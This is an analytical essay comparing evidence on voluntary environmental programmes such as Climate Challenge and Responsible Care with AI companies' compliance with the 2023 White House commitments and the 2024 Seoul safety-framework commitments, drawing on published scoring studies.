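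Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. Of these, 62 joined a voluntary environmental programme at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never did. The researchers first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, join late or never join, based on its size, politics and past spending. They then used those probabilities, instead of actual membership, to explain how much carbon dioxide the utility emitted per megawatt-hour from 1996 to 2000.

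Early joiners were under more political pressure than late joiners or utilities that never joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho measured this partly by how often a state's members of Congress voted with environmental groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their estimates imply that a score 22 points (one standard deviation) higher raised the odds of joining early rather than never by about 40%, and of joining early rather than late by about 50%. Late joiners did not differ detectably on this measure from utilities that never joined. Early joiners were also more likely to belong to the main trade association and to be among the four largest sellers in their state, and they had spent more on air pollution controls. Late joiners had spent less on these controls than utilities that never joined.

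Late joiners may have signed mainly to avoid standing out. Nine months after the ceremony, the non-profit Council on Economic Priorities put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. By October 1996 the Department of Energy was announcing that participants had promised almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged in 1992. A utility that joined later could expect the programme to look successful without its help.

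| Group | Utilities | Estimated difference from non-participants (tons of CO₂ per megawatt-hour) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early joiners | 62 | −0.486 | 0.180 |
| Late joiners | 21 | +0.194 | 0.223 |
| All participants | 83 | −0.055 | 0.152 |

Only the estimate for early joiners differs significantly from zero. Delmas and Montes-Sancho express the results as a relative decrease of 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants. These figures appear to be yearly averages, since the US average in 1996 was 0.69 tons, so a cut of 0.486 tons would be 70%, and a fifth of that is 14.1%. The direction of the early-joiner estimate is more credible than its size, because utilities that on average generated 78% of their power from fossil fuels are unlikely to have cut their emission rate by 70% in four years. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.84 tons, and its upper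 end is higher than the 1996 average.

The direction is also in some doubt. The model explains the level of emissions after 1995, not the change since joining, and it includes no measure of each utility's earlier emission rate, so some of the gap may predate the programme. The method also assumes that state politics affected emissions only through Climate Challenge, but a state that pressed its utilities to join might also have pressed them to burn less coal.

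Across the programme as a whole, participants did not cut emissions detectably more than non-participants. An earlier study by Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider found the same for the first two years at 50 large utilities east of the Rocky Mountains.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* describes the late joiners as cooperating symbolically, which makes them nominal members, and reserves the term "free riding" for utilities that stayed out. An earlier draft, subtitled "Are late joiners the free riders?", treated free riding and symbolic cooperation as much the same thing. Both the late joiners and the utilities that stayed out would have gained if the programme had prevented regulation. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that the early joiners tolerated nominal members because a longer list of participants helped the agreement survive.

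### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body for the US chemical industry, created the Responsible Care code in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Jennifer Nash, who studies such codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public distrusts.

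Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, whose codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities rather than results. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but the code didn't specify by how much, and a programme to save office paper could have met the requirement. Members assessed their own progress. The association could revoke a company's membership for persistent failure to comply, but it had never done so when King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

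King and Lenox used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of emissions from individual factories. Their sample covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They calculated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far it was above or below that level.

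Responsible Care members improved on this score more slowly than non-members, by about 6% of a standard deviation a year, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the fixed-effects model. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme brought no improvement than that it did harm. Their models also explain little of the variation between firms, since emissions often fall in one step when a company installs new equipment.

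Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could truthfully have reported great progress since the late 1980s. But after 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to companies outside it. If so, this benefit would look like a failure in a comparison of members with non-members.

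Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubted that the fixed-effects result meant much, because few plants had changed status and some of the production data were poor. For example, a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the ratio of its output to the previous year's as 0.8, 8 or 80. They extended the data to 2001 and used instrumental variables, including the characteristics of a company's other plants and whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

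In the draft, a simple comparison linked membership to roughly 20% more toxic air pollution per employee. Correcting for who joined reduced this to between 3% and 5%, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate ruled out a cut of more than about 2%. In the final version, published in 2013 with more plants, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year. The size of the estimate depends on the details of the analysis, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

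The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants over the same period and found that participation in Responsible Care reduced accidents. They used regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrument, since it should affect whether a company joins but not whether its plants have accidents. Perhaps members took more care over accidents because an explosion is visible and immediately expensive, whereas neighbours may never notice a small rise in emissions. A review of Responsible Care that looked only at pollution would have missed the reduction in accidents.

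These studies describe Responsible Care when its members checked themselves. A defender of the programme, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), replied to King and Lenox that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. Independent certification became mandatory for all participants in 2005, so the older findings do not show how well the programme works now.

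The new rule also lets researchers compare how members' records changed after 2005 with how non-members' records changed. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* makes this comparison for accidents at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. The method does not require explaining why companies joined years earlier, but it assumes that members and non-members would have followed similar trends if the rule had not changed. Companies that expected to fail certification could also have left, which would improve the members' average without making any plant safer. King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the more successful programmes often use outside checks. He adds that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

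### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals to 33% below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50% below them by 1995. Any cuts that companies had made between 1988 and 1991 counted towards the targets, although the programme could not have caused them.

Economists still disagree about the cuts that came later. Vidovic, Neha Khanna and Delgado (2013) divide the research on voluntary programmes into two camps. Madhu Khanna and Damon (1999) and Bi and Madhu Khanna (2012) find the programmes quite effective, while Gamper-Rabindran (2006) and Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007, 2012) find them ineffective at best. Vidovic and Neha Khanna therefore belong to one of the camps they describe.

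The programmes' effect is hard to measure partly because the companies that joined may already have been improving. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite Khanna and Damon, and an earlier study of 33/50 by Arora and Cason, as finding that firms with larger past reductions were more likely to join voluntary programmes. These firms might well have kept cutting emissions without 33/50. Khanna and Damon used a two-stage method to correct for this, as Delmas and Montes-Sancho later did, so their result depends on how well the first stage captures why companies joined. For instance, a company's unpublished plan to replace an old plant could affect both its decision to join and its later emissions, but would not appear in any register.

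### Whether poor performers join more readily when nobody is expelled

A programme that never expels anyone should appeal to companies with something to hide, a problem economists call adverse selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses it separately from moral hazard, which here means that members make less effort after joining.

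Most of the companies in Responsible Care in 1990 had not chosen the programme. They already belonged to the trade association when it made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members that year polluted more than other firms of similar size in the same lines of business, which seems to fit the prediction, but the companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 offer a better test. They also polluted more than the firms that stayed out, though the difference was smaller and only just statistically significant. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

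Dirtier companies may also join for good reasons. They have more to learn from other members, and they can often start with cheap improvements that cleaner companies made long ago. Other programmes offer a more direct reward. Firms certified under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, for example, can delay inspections and potential fines (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011), which could appeal most to a company that expects to fail an inspection.

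Responsible Care expelled no members, so we can't tell from its record whether a real threat of expulsion would have kept poor performers out. Answering that requires comparing programmes, as Lenox and Nash did with four trade associations in 2003, though the industries differ as well as the rules. An association can put some pressure on members without expelling them. According to Delmas and Montes-Sancho, Lenox and Nash describe meetings where members share their experience and managers of lagging firms feel pressure to catch up. The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body went further, twice passing its own assessment of a company to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

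### What could carry over to AI companies

These studies were possible because reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory was compulsory for members and non-members alike and began before Responsible Care did. The list of chemicals changed over the years, but the 246 that King and Lenox used stayed on it throughout their study, so they could also compare one year with the next. They warned that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries. No AI pledge has a record comparable to the inventory. The available scores mostly depend on what companies choose to publish, and they seldom include a measurement from before the company signed.

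The small number of AI companies is a further obstacle. King and Lenox had 8,908 yearly observations of firms, while a study that followed 20 AI companies for six years would have 120. Even if half of the companies were members and the data were no noisier than those on chemicals, the margin of error would be about five times as wide, which is too wide to detect a difference as small as the one King and Lenox found.

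The findings on which companies join are the most likely to apply to AI. A large, well-known developer has more to lose from a scandal elsewhere in the industry, as large chemical companies did, and a company that joins late may do so because its absence has become noticeable. The earliest signatories of the White House commitments also tend to score best, although, as with Climate Challenge, it is hard to tell whether they improved more or started ahead. State politics is less likely to matter in the same way, because AI developers sell their products almost everywhere, while a utility is tied to the states it serves.

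Responsible Care also shows that companies can adopt every required practice without improving the outcome those practices target. Similarly, a company could publish a safety framework without making its models any safer, and a delivery rate of 100% would not rule this out.

The estimates from the chemical studies, such as the 15.9% increase in toxic pollution, cannot be used to predict how much an AI pledge might raise or lower risk, because AI models have no equivalent of a toxicity-weighted pound. The studies also do not give a reason to expect AI signatories to do worse than non-signatories, since the results for pollution and accidents differ even within one programme.

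For some promises, outside testers could build a partial substitute for an emissions register. They could put the same dangerous requests to every publicly available model each year, whether or not its developer had signed a pledge, and count how many each one refused. Testers can also still run models that some companies released with downloadable weights before signing.

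## The 2023 White House commitments: sixteen companies scored on thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues checked what each of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments had published against thirty yes-or-no indicators. The resulting 480 scores are the closest thing to a register of the companies' compliance. They show what each company could document at the end of 2024, but not what changed after it signed, because there are no earlier scores to compare them with.

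### What the companies promised

The White House grouped the eight commitments under safety, security and trust. Under safety, companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They also promised to share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers. Under security, companies promised to protect unreleased model weights and to help outsiders find and report flaws.

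The other four commitments concern public trust. Companies promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, report what their systems can and cannot do, prioritize research on societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple signed in July 2024, after announcing its Apple Intelligence product.

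The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covered only new models that surpassed models such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this restriction appeared in an accompanying document rather than in the list of promises. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), revised the scope but still excluded any new model that did not surpass the same company's previous best.

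The July text also did not explain how test results should affect the decision to release a model, or when a company should let the public download its weights, as Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A company could therefore find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. The detailed promise on marking AI-generated content covered audio and images but not text.

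### How the researchers scored the companies

Wang and colleagues wrote two to seven indicators for each commitment, using the commitment's own wording. They accepted only material that a company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They judged each company mainly on its flagship model, such as OpenAI's o1, or on a product, such as Palantir's AIP, if the company mostly did not build models.

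Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people who each awarded points at random about half the time would agree on about half the scores. After a correction for chance, the researchers' agreement is roughly 0.5 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, so a difference of one or two points between companies means little.

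The figures below come from the paper's grid of indicator scores, which sometimes differs from its prose. Microsoft's score is 83.3% in the prose, but its points in the grid add up to 73.3%, and the written reasons for each score support the lower figure. The average for all companies is 52.3% in the prose and 53.3% in the grid.

| Company | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member | Points out of 30 | Points given because a duty did not apply |
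|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 4 |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 0 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 0 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 1 |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 16 | 4 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 15 | 4 |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 15 | 4 |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 14 | 7 |
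| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 13 | 4 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 12 | 4 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 11 | 0 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 4 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 0 |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 0 |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Apple's score is not quite comparable with the rest because it had about five months between signing and the cut-off date, while every other company had at least fifteen.

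### How uneven the scores are

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September.

These two comparisons cover largely the same companies, because the July signatories are the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but this suggests that signing early did not by itself go with a high score. Utilities that joined Climate Challenge early also differed from the others in more than when they joined.

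The Forum members make up 38% of the signatories but hold 134 of the 256 points awarded, or 52%. The Gini coefficient is 0.20 and the effective number of contributors is 14.2 out of 16. These concentration figures are calculated from the grid and do not appear in the paper. The work looks only mildly concentrated on this evidence, but no company could score more than 30, however much work it did. The total also includes 36 points that companies received because a duty did not apply to them. Excluding those points raises the Forum members' share to 59% and the Gini coefficient to 0.26.

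The gap between the groups varies a good deal by commitment. The next table shows the two groups' averages, also calculated from the grid.

| Commitment | Indicators | All sixteen | Six Forum members | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% | 44% | 10% |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% | 75% | 10% |
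| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 50% | 27% |

The abstract gives 17% for protecting model weights, not 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which received all three points because, as far as the researchers knew, it does not develop frontier models. Without those points, the sixteen companies earned 8 out of 48, or 17%, and all eight points went to Forum members. Palantir's three points account for the entire 10% that the table shows for the other companies.

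The scoring for outsiders' reports of flaws is stricter than the promise. Companies promised either to set up a new bounty or prize for people who find flaws in their AI systems or to add those systems to an existing bounty programme. The researchers gave one point for each, so a company that did exactly what it promised could score just 50%. If either option counts as full delivery, the average rises from 34% to 50%, because all six Forum members delivered, but only Adobe and Inflection did among the other ten companies.

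### Cheap promises and costly ones

All sixteen companies received a point for describing what their models can do and another for belonging to a forum that develops safety standards, both of which take little effort. The forum was the government-run US AI Safety Institute Consortium.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic received a point for sharing information with the government. Both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. Selling AI to government departments or testifying to Congress did not count, since neither is a lasting arrangement for sharing non-public safety information. Letting outsiders examine an unreleased model requires more of a company than joining a consortium, because they may find something that delays the launch.

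At least fourteen companies earned points on each of seven indicators. Forum members hold 40% of the points on these seven, hardly more than their 38% share of the signatories. On each of six other indicators, three companies or fewer earned points, excluding Palantir's automatic points. OpenAI and Anthropic earned three points each on these six, Google two, and Microsoft and Inflection one each, so Forum members hold 90% of the ten points. A single Gini coefficient for the whole pledge averages these very different patterns.

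However, cost is not the only possible reason that few companies score on an indicator. None received the point for helping citizens understand AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact, even though Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund partly for AI education. The researchers withheld the point because the fund was meant to explain only AI's capabilities.

Some companies also earned points with less work than the indicators suggest. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the external red-teaming point by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Salesforce reported two external red-teaming exercises of its own but did not earn the point, because it had not published enough about how they worked.

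### Why ten companies scored lower

The scores do not fit the pattern that free riding would produce, in which the other ten companies would fall furthest behind on work that mainly benefits outsiders and keep up on work that benefits themselves. The widest gap, 65 percentage points, is on outsiders' reports of flaws, although a company that pays people to find flaws in its own product is a main beneficiary. The next widest gap, 50 points, is on red-teaming, which the White House text describes as essential for building successful products.

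Sharing information fits the free-riding account better, because its benefits go largely to others. But the score partly measures Forum membership. Each of the six members received two points for belonging, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a group that shares information on risks. These points make up 12 of the members' combined 20 on this commitment. Removing both indicators for every company leaves the Forum members at 73% overall and the other companies at 42%, so counting membership explains only a little of the total gap.

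A company's main business predicts its score better than its size does. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, scored lowest, and Nvidia scored well below Anthropic, a far smaller company. A company that mainly develops the most capable general-purpose models has more reason to employ people who test for severe risks, and more to report when they do. All five companies that published safety evaluations covering severe risks were Forum members.

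The Forum members did not lead on every commitment. On support for society's greatest challenges, Anthropic scored zero and Amazon 33%, while IBM and Salesforce each scored 67%. IBM had promised $30 million worth of technology and services for water management, and Salesforce was supporting non-profits that work on climate problems. Companies seem to have contributed most on commitments that resembled their existing work, which would produce uneven scores even if no company were free riding.

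The scoring rules narrow the gap between Forum members and other companies by giving automatic points for duties that do not fit a company's business. Companies outside the Forum received 31 of the 36 automatic points, mostly because their flagship models do not produce audio or images. Without the indicators on which each company received automatic points, Forum members average 74% and the others 34%, a gap of 40 percentage points instead of 34.

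The researchers may not have applied this allowance evenly. They scored both Palantir and Scale AI on a product rather than a model, but excused only Palantir from protecting model weights. The same allowance would raise Scale AI from 40% to 50%. Adobe's zero for safety research may also be a poor fit, because Adobe publishes research on fairness in AI, which the researchers did not count as safety. Such changes could reorder the lower half of the table, but they would not close the gap of ten points out of thirty between the average Forum member and the average company outside it.

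Willingness to publish probably explains more. Nine companies received no point for internal red-teaming, but six of them (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Salesforce and Stability AI) had published something about red-teaming their systems. Salesforce reported nineteen internal exercises. The six scored nothing because they did not say which risks they tested for, or did not separate internal from external work. If all six had documented their tests to the required standard, seven of the ten companies outside the Forum would have the point, instead of only Nvidia.

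The same explanation fits the scores for protecting model weights. Ee and O'Brien describe the weights as the core intellectual property behind AI systems, so a developer has a strong commercial reason to guard them whether or not it has signed a commitment. Some of the ten companies that scored zero probably protected their weights without disclosing how, and others probably had little to guard. Meta, which scored zero, lets the public download some of its most advanced models.

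The public reporting commitment helps test how much of the gap secrecy can explain, because a company that publishes nothing has not kept it, whatever the company does in private. The gap here is 27 percentage points, smaller than the overall 34 but still substantial, so companies outside the Forum delivered less even where undisclosed work could not count. Relevance may again explain part of the gap, since testing whether a model helps with biological weapons makes more sense for a general chatbot than for Adobe's image generator.

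Willingness alone is not enough for a high score either. Eight companies had published material on how they were meeting the commitments: the six Forum members, Inflection and Salesforce. Inflection still scored only 37% and Salesforce 50%. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty programme that did not clearly cover its AI systems, so the researchers did not award the point.

### Whether the high scores are deserved

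The researchers used only what companies published, so a company may outscore another that does better work but describes it less well. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signatures, gives reasons to doubt some of the highest scorers' points. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its bounties, citing a 2023 document from the company. But Zach Stein-Perlman, who rates AI developers for AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models.

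OpenAI also has full marks for red-teaming. Transformer repeats a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in 2024, into a single week, and quotes an OpenAI whistleblower: "We basically failed at the process." The scoring method excludes press reports, so this one would not have affected the score. OpenAI's score was also based on o1, a later model, so both accounts could be correct.

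Stein-Perlman thought that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. That sounds more generous than an average score of 53%, but the difference comes mostly from how strictly one reads the promises. He thought the commitment on bounties was worded so vaguely that a company could meet it with a programme that excludes many problems with models. Wang and colleagues required evidence for each part of a promise, but they too gave credit for steps in the right direction, even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received its point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse.

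Wang and colleagues report that in 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven July signatories how they had kept each promise, and that all except Inflection replied. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing or public reporting. Her review also relied on what the companies chose to disclose.

### The commitments since 2024

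The commitments have no fixed end date. In the White House text, the companies say they intend to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The White House presented the pledge as an interim step toward government action and was preparing an executive order on AI at the time.

Little is on record about the commitments' status since then. A policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Voluntary Commitments to US Government from Companies developing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists both 2023 rounds as "adopted", and the announcement of the second round is on an archived White House website. Neither is evidence that the companies still act on what they signed. The commitments included no way to monitor them, so a signatory could stop keeping one without telling anyone.

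Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges publish a report, for example six months after signing, on what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. They suggest that other developers could copy a page on which Anthropic matches its commitments to its actions, though it gives only Anthropic's own account. They also released their scores and reasoning, so another team could apply the same indicators to the companies' current models. If the ten lower scorers had caught up, that would be evidence against free riding, although better documentation alone could also raise their scores.

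## The Seoul commitments: from signature to published framework

Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. These commitments are easier to check than the White House commitments because each company promised to publish a safety framework by a fixed date. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published one. It is harder to say why the other eight have not, and how much the frameworks bind the companies that wrote them.

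### What the companies promised

The text in AGORA's archive contains eight numbered promises, most of them about severe risks. Companies agreed to assess their frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and plan what to do if a model crosses one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep its risk below the threshold. The last three promises cover responsibilities within the company, public transparency, and outsiders' role in assessing risks.

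A company has some freedom in how it meets the commitments. It can define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or by the setting where people use the model. It can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, though it should share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. It can also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

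Signatories also affirmed existing good practices, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights, which largely repeat the White House commitments. The framework was the main addition. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government press release announcing the pledge, limited the request to companies that had not already published a framework, which exempted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

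### Twenty signatories and twelve frameworks

The deadline for publishing a framework was the AI summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed the commitments only three days earlier, according to MLex. A company that signs so late either has a framework nearly ready or is accepting a deadline it will probably miss. Nvidia and Magic had published their frameworks by March, but MiniMax and 01.AI still had none at the end of the year.

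Several companies published their frameworks just in time. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from Paris during the summit, lists new frameworks from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, along with updates from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks by March, including xAI's draft, and the same twelve in December 2025. The share of signatories with a published framework therefore rose from 3 of 16 (19%) at signing to 12 of 20 (60%) ten months later, and stayed there for the rest of 2025.

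The table gives each signatory's position, with the depth score that SaferAI's researchers gave its framework.

| Signatory | Signed | What it has published | First published | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 34% |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework | 2023 | 33% |
| G42 | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | 24% |
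| Meta | May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | By May 2024 | 20% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | 18% |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | 18% |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | 16% |
| xAI | May 2024 | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | 16% |
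| Magic | February 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | 11% |
| Naver | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | 10% |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By March 2025 | 8% |
| IBM | May 2024 | Summary of its existing AI governance | – | – |
| Samsung | May 2024 | Safety framework for on-device AI only | – | – |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | Nothing | – | – |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | Nothing | – | – |
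| MiniMax | February 2025 | Nothing | – | – |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | Nothing | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | Nothing | – | – |
| Zhipu AI | May 2024 | Nothing | – | – |

The evidence from 2026 is thinner, but it points to the same twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues updated their paper after February 2026, and it still lists the six companies at the bottom of the table as having published no framework. The changes recorded since then are revisions by companies that already had a framework. METR lists five new versions of Anthropic's policy, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4. xAI now calls its document a Frontier AI Framework.

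IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. METR excludes them from the twelve because IBM's summary does not explain how it would manage severe risks and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on devices. If both counted as having delivered, the rate would be 70%.

Size does not explain who published. Magic, a start-up, published a framework, while IBM and Samsung, both very large companies, did not. Frameworks are also short. Stelling and colleagues reviewed over 100 pages for all twelve companies, or about ten pages each. Writing one costs little compared with training a frontier model. A reluctant company probably worries more about being held to what it writes than about the cost, or thinks the pledge covers none of its models.

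Mistral AI develops general-purpose models, so it has less excuse than a phone maker for not publishing a framework. It may have one that the public can't see, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of the most advanced models supply frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Giving a framework only to the AI Office would not fulfil the Seoul commitment to publish one.

### The Midas Project's grades and xAI's missed deadline

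The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories soon after the Paris summit. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B−, and six companies received an F.

The following month, METR found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had published something it counted as a framework, a higher total than the Midas Project's. The results are compatible because the two groups used different standards. The Midas Project named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among the companies that fell short. Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft, while Mistral AI had published nothing. The delivery rate for the original signatories is therefore 63% if publishing a document is enough, and 38% if the document has to contain everything the company promised.

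The Midas Project's announcement does not name the companies that received an F. METR's list also shows six of the original sixteen without a full framework, so they may well be the same companies. The grades are one organisation's judgement, and it found the risk thresholds vague even at the companies that did best.

xAI's record shows how much a yes-or-no count can miss. The company published its draft at the Paris summit and set itself a deadline of 10 May to finish it. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported The Midas Project's finding that the date had passed without a final version. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes.

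xAI published its final framework in August. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI had removed the draft's specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability were already above them. xAI may have had a good reason for this, but a company that drops a limit its newest model has just exceeded should explain why, and signatories to the Seoul commitments agreed to give reasons for such changes.

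AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticises the final version's standard for the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. Under that standard, xAI would accept a model that is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. AI Lab Watch argues that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic cases of a model pursuing such aims.

xAI now states in xAI's *Trust & Safety* that it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models. If so, it has corrected the omission that drew the most criticism. It is nevertheless one of three companies with failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which also considers research and other safety practices. METR counted xAI as having a framework throughout, from the draft to the weaker final version.

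### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR's December 2025 comparison checks twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates, but they differ more on the elements that would constrain a company.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
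| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Measures to test a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all four, and the same six have all nine. If a framework had to contain every element to count, the delivery rate would fall from 60% to 30%. That test is stricter than the Seoul text, which allows thresholds based on something other than capabilities and does not mention every element on METR's list. All six companies except G42 also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members led on the White House commitments.

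METR records whether an element is present, while Stelling and colleagues score how firmly and fully each company commits to it. Anthropic scored highest, and OpenAI was within a point of it at 33%. The other ten companies scored well below these two, with eight at 20% or less.

The largest gap between typical and best practice was in governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. The median score was 20%, but a company that combined the best provisions of its peers would have reached 75%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk. Large companies have long used both arrangements in other parts of their business, so it is hard to attribute these low scores to AI safety being new.

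Novelty better explains the scores on analysing risk, where even the best provisions combined would reach only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the level of risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without stating how to measure severity. This weakness is particularly serious under the Seoul pledge, because the threshold for an intolerable risk is supposed to determine when a company stops.

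SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a conflict of interest, but this has little effect on the overall results, as the median is still 18% without G42. The case may also show that outside advice helps, since G42 is not among the best-known developers but produced a fuller framework than most of its larger competitors. Paying for such advice could be a cheap way for the core to raise the standard of other signatories' frameworks.

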